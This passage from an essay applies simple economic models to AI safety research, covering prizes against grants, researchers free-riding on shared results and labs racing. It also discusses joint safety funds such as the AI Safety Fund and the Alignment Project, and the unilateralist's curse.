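More recent contests have been smaller or have asked for essays. Delaney mentions a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find the hidden trigger in a model with a backdoor. It resembles the example that opened the first section, and entrants could easily tell what would count as success. Patel also ran an essay contest that asked, among other things, how to spend the OpenAI Foundation's money. In 2026 the organisers of another competition published *Twelve essays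 we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. Organisers can find good writers and new proposals through these essay contests, but the contests provide little evidence about whether a prize can get someone to do months of technical work.

The organisers' announcements give the number of entries and winners, but not the number of people who considered entering and decided against it. The closest thing to a record of those people is the discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, where one person had stayed out because a winning entry would have taken about a month, and another had stopped thinking about the prize altogether. One participant suggested surveying applicants, but that would have missed everyone who never applied. One of the organisers promised to write up the lessons learned, but a reader who looked for the post later couldn't find it.

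This gap makes it impossible to check the entry models against real safety prizes. If a prize draws ten entries, it may be that ten people heard about it, or that a thousand did and 990 chose not to enter. A funder could find out cheaply by asking people to register their interest early, then asking those who drop out what they did instead, how they rated their chances, and whether they had any evidence about the problem.

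### Prizes or grants

Delaney argues that prizes let a funder pay only for work that turned out to be valuable, without needing to know in advance who will succeed. Delaney concedes in a footnote that the winner might have done the work anyway. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an entry in Patel's essay contest, notes that most philanthropic money goes to people and organisations before they produce results, and argues that paying for results deserves far more discussion.

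Delaney also argues that a funder with high investment returns can more than double its money by paying later. A reader of the post replied that this works only if the funder earns higher returns than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today. The funder does have an advantage when entrants have nothing to invest, but those entrants are also the ones who most need money at the start.

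The case for grants is that they buy more dependable work. Rethink Priorities points out that high salaries would buy roughly full-time research, whereas a prize might buy ten hours of someone's time. After reading the comments on the AI Alignment Prize, one organiser came to a similar view and suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, because beginners need gradual rewards.

Grant programmes are also contests, since applicants don't get back the time they spend on a proposal. In the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. Applicants who did the extra work of writing a full proposal therefore had a better than even chance of funding. A prize could also ask for a short outline before anyone commits months to a project.

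Delaney also posted the essay on a forum under the name OscarD (2026), and a commenter called Austin gave a more practical reply. Austin supported experiments with prizes but thought that their advocates underestimate the work of finding entrants. In Austin's view, approaching people directly, making it easy for them to take part, and giving them feedback quickly all matter more than the size of the prize. Austin cited a book review contest run by the blog ACX, which has been very good at finding talent, and some large essay prizes from Open Philanthropy, which were less impressive. These are one person's impressions of writing contests, so they may not apply to research that needs expensive computing time.

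In the five-researcher model, the foundation could reach the 5 percent target with the original prize of 100 if it lowered what each entrant gives up by 10.5. To an optimist at that level of entry, a saving of 1 is worth as much as an extra 3.4 in prize money, because the optimist keeps the saving even without winning. ARC offered one such saving by letting anyone send in a rough outline. If the staff had time, they would reply that it qualified, might qualify or was unlikely to qualify.

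## Predicting who joins shared safety work, and whether enough do

So far, the five researchers have entered for a lead or a prize that only one can win. People also work on safety because they want the problem solved, whoever solves it. If we add this public benefit to the entry example, we can predict how many people will take part and compare that with the number who should.

### When a solution helps everyone

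Suppose a method that works is worth R to the researcher who wins the lead on it, and b to each of the five researchers, including those who stayed out. An optimist's entry adds to the public benefit only if the other four stay out. If x is again the chance that each researcher enters when the direction works, this happens with probability (1 − x)^4. Optimists who randomise must find entry worth exactly what they give up, so

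0.7 · [R · S + b · (1 − x)^4] = w,

where S is an entrant's chance of winning the lead if the direction works.

With w at 40, a rival prize of 100 and no public benefit, a working direction goes untried 18.8 percent of the time, as before. If there is instead no prize and a solution is worth 100 to each of the five, each optimist enters only 19 percent of the time, and a working direction goes untried 49.7 percent of the time.

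Any of the optimists would enter if sure that nobody else would, because 70 is more than 40. They hold back because someone else may do the work. A larger group makes this worse. With ten researchers who would each gain 100, a solution is worth twice as much in total, but a working direction goes untried 53.7 percent of the time.

The five could do better by choosing one entry probability for all optimists and counting the full benefit to everyone, 500. They would then set 0.7 · 500 · (1 − x)^4 equal to 40, so each optimist would enter 60 percent of the time and a working direction would go untried only 6.6 percent of the time.

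### Too many entrants or too few

A rival prize causes the opposite error. When the five compete for a prize of 100, an entrant wins 57.1 percent of the time if the direction works. That includes the 26.2 percent of the time when nobody else would have tried it. In the other 30.9 percent, the entrant takes a prize that another researcher would have won, and the world gains nothing extra.

Entrants therefore ignore both the chance that they will duplicate someone else's work and the benefit of a solution to other people. With a prize of 100, these errors cancel when the solution's total value is about 218, because 57.1 percent of the prize then equals 26.2 percent of that value. This is the same value that justified the prize in the last section. Too many people enter if the value is lower, and too few if it is higher.

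The table compares the best common entry rule with what happens when researchers care only about the prize, or only about their own fifth of the total value.

| Total value of a solution | Untried under the best common rule | Untried with a rival prize of 100 | Untried with only a public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.7% | 18.8% | 100% |
| 218 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% |
| 500 | 6.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
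| 1,000 | 2.8% | 18.8% | 20.9% |

If a solution is worth 500 in total and a foundation also pays a prize of 100, both the solution and the prize motivate researchers. A working direction then goes untried 7.0 percent of the time, very close to the rate under the best rule. A prize of 102.5 would match that rate exactly.

By inference, safety research can have too many teams on some problems and too few on others. Work that earns a lot of credit but helps few people, such as slightly improving the score on a popular benchmark, probably attracts too many teams. A tool that would protect the users of every AI company probably attracts too few, unless the credit for building it is also large.

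### Agreeing on who does the work

All these figures assume that the researchers decide separately. The next table shows what they could gain by coordinating when a solution is worth 100 to each of them and there is no prize. The group's average gain is the benefit to all five minus the outside options that entrants give up.

| Arrangement | Chance that a working direction goes untried | Group's average gain |
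|---|---|---|
| Each researcher decides alone | 49.7% | 107 |
| One named researcher enters after an encouraging test | 30% | 155 |
| Each optimist enters 60 percent of the time | 6.6% | 174 |
| One named researcher enters whatever the test result | 0% | 210 |
| All five pool their tests, and one enters if at least two are encouraging | 3.1% | 213 |

The second arrangement needs no enforcement. The named researcher has reason to enter after an encouraging test, and another optimist would expect only 21 from joining, because the named researcher has probably already entered. The fourth arrangement needs a small payment of at least 10 from the others, because after a discouraging test the named researcher expects only 30 from entering and gives up 40.

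In this example, pooling the evidence adds little once the group has named someone to attempt the problem, because a solution is so valuable that even a doubtful attempt is worth making. Pooling adds more when a solution is less valuable. If a solution were worth only 100 in total, pooling the tests would raise the group's gain from 15 to about 22.

A funder that can't name specific people to enter can pay grants instead. A grant of 32 to every entrant would make optimists enter 60 percent of the time. The grant is four fifths of what an entrant gives up, because four fifths of the benefit goes to other people. When a solution protects millions of people, almost all the benefit goes to others, so the right grant is close to a full salary. But grants appeal to pessimists more than prizes do, as the last section showed.

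### Who is likely to take part

Unequal stakes can solve the problem without any agreement. Suppose a solution is still worth 500 in total, but 300 goes to one researcher and 50 to each of the other four. The researcher with the large stake expects at least 90 from entering, even after a discouraging test, so always enters. None of the other four would enter, even alone, because an optimist among them would expect only 35.

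A low outside option has a similar effect. If all five researchers gain 100 but one gives up only 10 by entering, that researcher can enter after either test result, and the other four can leave the work to them.

The model therefore predicts that whoever has the most at stake or the least to give up will do the shared work, while others benefit without contributing. This suggests that an AI company with many customers might pay for research that its smaller rivals also use. But the prediction covers only who has a reason to act, not whether whoever gives up least has the skills or computing time to succeed.

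Companies also have private reasons to do some kinds of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing companies that build products on it. Competition generally makes those companies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the value of its safety work. Both errors from the entry example therefore appear here, at different levels of the market. Tsoy's model covers ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

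Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies do too little about catastrophic risks in particular. A company that stops its model from inventing facts gains customers, but preventing a rare disaster brings no reliable advantage. Exploratory research is also expensive at the start and produces ideas that competitors can copy. In a survey Trout cites, 70 percent of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included frequent, smaller harms such as biased decisions. That fits Trout's argument, although researchers' desire for more safety research does not show that the present amount is inefficient.

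Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance through a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI companies. The insurer would have reason to pay for safety research because it would cover all the companies and keep more of the benefit. In the terms of the example, one participant would hold most of the stake. Trout accepts that the insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its clients' products.

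### What changes when companies race

In several economic models, competitors share a danger while competing for commercial leadership or military power rather than a safety result. These models can still help predict how much companies will do for one another's safety and what that work will achieve.

Gan measures the pressure to race with a hurdle, the cut in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a lab in a race, the hurdle is

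N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π.

With three labs (N = 3), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25 percent, a commercial prize worth half the industry's value (π = 0.5), and a κ of 0.075, where κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that binds every lab, it is 0.25 percent. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points come from labs ignoring the danger to the others, and 7.5 from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

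These are the same two errors as in the research example, but when a lab speeds up, they work in the same direction. The lab ignores the harm to others, which adds to its urge to compete for customers. In safety research, the errors partly offset each other, because people who enter feel the urge to compete for credit but ignore the benefit to others. This suggests that rivalry may bring useful extra effort to a safety problem even where it makes AI development more dangerous.

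The 7.5 points come from assumptions rather than measurement. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, and the contest accounts for whatever the other causes can't explain. The scenario also assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the extra danger if one removes that cause first and 39 percent if one removes it second. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, these shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.

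The scenario also shows how little one volunteer might achieve. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. The common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so the single lab achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company would have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not cover the speed of development, so in the model each lab has as much reason to race as before.

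The accord could still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The drop would be limited because labs would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

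This offset matters for shared safety research because a published result makes every lab's safety work more productive. In Gan's scenario, a 25 percent rise in that productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The public benefit b in the research example may therefore be smaller than a solution's technical merit suggests, though most of it remains. But safety effort is fixed in Gan's game, so the model can't predict which labs would volunteer for joint research.

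### When companies slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about safety progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, both face a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

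Suppose both companies are level with the threshold, and crossing it would create a constant rate of disaster. Pacing means advancing together exactly as fast as safety does. From the model's payoffs, both companies earn at least as much by pacing forever as by racing forever if the rate of disaster is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

For example, suppose α is 30 percent a year at top speed, β is 20 percent, and safety advances half as fast as the companies could. Pacing is then better for both if the rate of disaster is above 5 percent a year. If safety advances at 80 percent of top speed, that threshold falls to 2 percent.

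This doesn't guarantee that the companies will pace. A company that breaks away raises its profit at 30 percent, rather than the 10 percent it gets when both advance. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't.

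The danger depends on the more advanced company, so a company achieves nothing by pausing while a rival that is level or ahead keeps racing. Like a researcher whose entry helps the others only if nobody else enters, it has to consider what difference its own action makes, given what others will do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas in Gan's, better safety research leads labs to race faster. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it, so a lower danger makes speed less risky. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can instead follow the safety threshold as it rises, so faster safety progress reduces what they lose by waiting. Even so, a racing equilibrium can still exist when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Neither model is enough to tell whether shared safety research would slow a real race. The answer probably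 depends on whether companies can see and respond to one another's speed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread across more companies, the industry spends more on speed, and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if anyone reaches AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so the company may as well try to win.

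That last result does not apply to a research contest with an outside option. A researcher who stays out keeps w and loses nothing if someone else's project fails, so a rational researcher never enters at an expected loss. The result about budgets is more relevant. Giving every company more resources always speeds up the race, but it can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can also pay for safety. This suggests that a subsidy for joint safety work would do more in a concentrated industry, if companies can't shift their own safety spending to speed.

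The Chicago account also reports that a company that credibly commits to moving slowly should cause its rivals to slow down. Gan finds that the effect depends on the size of the commercial prize, so a company can't rely on its rivals to follow its example. If the prize is small compared with what labs would keep anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals speed up. With Gan's baseline numbers, a little restraint has no effect on rivals, and a lot of restraint makes them slow part of the way.

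### What rivals know about each other

Publishing more information can help or hurt. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a research capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without a disaster if it wins. Every unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. With performances k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

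e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

When both states know both capabilities, they take more care with safety the further apart they are. In the limit where the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to 1, where Δ is the gap in capability and η is how much a state minds losing to its rival. If η is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 takes no risk, but one with a gap of 0.09 accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster.

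If each state knows only its own capability, the more capable one takes fewer risks because it expects to be ahead. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Their case where states don't know even their own capability is the safest, or at least never less safe than private information.

One of the four historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme to discourage the United States, which could not check the claims and built missiles faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model but does not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose all four cases to illustrate the model's predictions.

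Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two papers disagree partly because states in the 2023 model choose their safety level only once, so they can't later punish a rival for racing.

Competitors in these models have private information about their own strength or progress, not about whether the prize is worth winning, so nobody suffers a winner's curse. One inference for safety research is that test results and progress reports may need different disclosure rules. Test results help others judge whether a research direction works, while progress reports show how close the race is. Knowing how close it is may discourage a distant follower from duplicating the work, or push two close teams to skip their checks.

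Another result in the 2023 paper applies more directly to shared work. Suppose the loser's conduct also affects the risk, and the winner's safety counts for only a share γ of the total. When neither state knows its capability, each then multiplies its safety effort by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η),

unless it was already at the maximum. If both states' conduct counts equally and η is 0.9, each cuts its effort by 45 percent. Each state leaves part of the job to the other, much as the researchers did with a public benefit.

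### Joint programmes and who takes part

Some AI companies already pay for shared safety research. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as funders, along with philanthropic donors such as Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The grants go to independent researchers. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first.

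The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) reports more than 100 proposals for the second group of grants. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. If the organisers can identify the bottlenecks correctly, funding these projects comes close to naming who should do each piece of work, which was the most efficient way to avoid gaps in the five-researcher example.

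The Alignment Project is larger. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each and an average of roughly £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. The first grants went to projects in eight countries.

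In both programmes, companies supply money and outsiders do much of the work. One explanation, from the entry model, is that academics and independent researchers may give up less by doing this work than a company's own staff would. But companies may also want outsiders because their evaluations are more credible, and contributing to a public fund brings good publicity. We can't tell from this pattern which motive matters most.

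More than 800 applications for about 60 grants means that many researchers will work on alignment if someone covers most of what they give up, although applying takes far less work than doing the project. The number of applications doesn't show that enough researchers would do this work without a grant.

Pay figures for safety researchers and the jobs they turn down would show how large those grants need to be, but few are public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes pay at leading labs as ever-growing and cites a July 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta had hired an Apple employee with a package worth over $200 million. The package was about 20 times the original size of the AI Safety Fund. The case is extreme and the job was not in safety, so it is weak evidence of what a typical applicant gives up. But it suggests that grants from a fund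 of that size can't attract the few people companies want most.

In the model, small changes in pay can affect whether anyone tries a direction that works. With a public benefit of 100 each and no prize, raising w from 40 to 60 increases the chance that a working direction goes untried from 49.7 to 82.5 percent. If w stays at 40 and each entrant gets a grant of 20, the chance falls from 49.7 to 20.9 percent. The grants cost 19 on average and raise the group's average gain by 52.

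Labs can also work together directly. Felstead lists joint tests of each other's models, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law discourages such work even where it would be legal. In the entry model, this legal risk, which only cooperating companies face, acts like a higher outside option. A joint pause probably carries the most risk, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. Gan notes that even the accord's promise of regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

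Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Chicago account that a rule for everyone relieves each company of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. Companies that call for common rules may therefore have commercial reasons as well as public-spirited ones. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it would do the work the rule requires alone.

### When one optimist can harm everyone

In the research example, an extra entrant wastes effort at worst, but some actions can hurt the whole group, such as publishing a technique that might help attackers more than defenders. If any one person can take the action, whoever is most optimistic about it effectively decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

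Suppose that publishing a technique would bring each of the five researchers a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, with even odds, and that each has a private test that is right 70 percent of the time. A researcher whose test is encouraging expects a gain of 40 from publication. If every researcher with an encouraging test publishes, a harmful technique is held back only when all five tests are discouraging, so it comes out 83 percent of the time. The average gain per person is then only 8.3.

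| Rule | Harmful technique published | Useful technique published | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any optimist publishes | 83% | 99.8% | 8.3 |
| Each optimist publishes 42 percent of the time | 49% | 82% | 16.7 |
| The group publishes if at least three tests are encouraging | 16% | 84% | 33.7 |

If a harmful technique would cause each person a loss of 200, an optimist would still expect to gain 10 from publication, but the first rule would lead to an average loss of 33 per person.

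The correction resembles the one for the winner's curse, because one person's decision to publish matters only if nobody else would have published. As with the empty field in the third section, an optimist in that position should suspect that the others' tests were discouraging and, before publishing, should ask them why they held back.

A vote works better than private caution because it uses everyone's evidence. It works less well if the researchers all relied on the same test, or if voting requires revealing the dangerous technique to many people.

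Shared harm can also bring competitors together. Trout describes how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole American nuclear industry, whose companies came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". They set up an industry body that raised safety standards, with federal regulators as a check. Fear of further damage to the industry also made them less open. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to come out, other plant owners pressed for an out-of-court settlement. AI companies that fear for a shared reputation may likewise cooperate to prevent accidents while resisting efforts to publish what went wrong.
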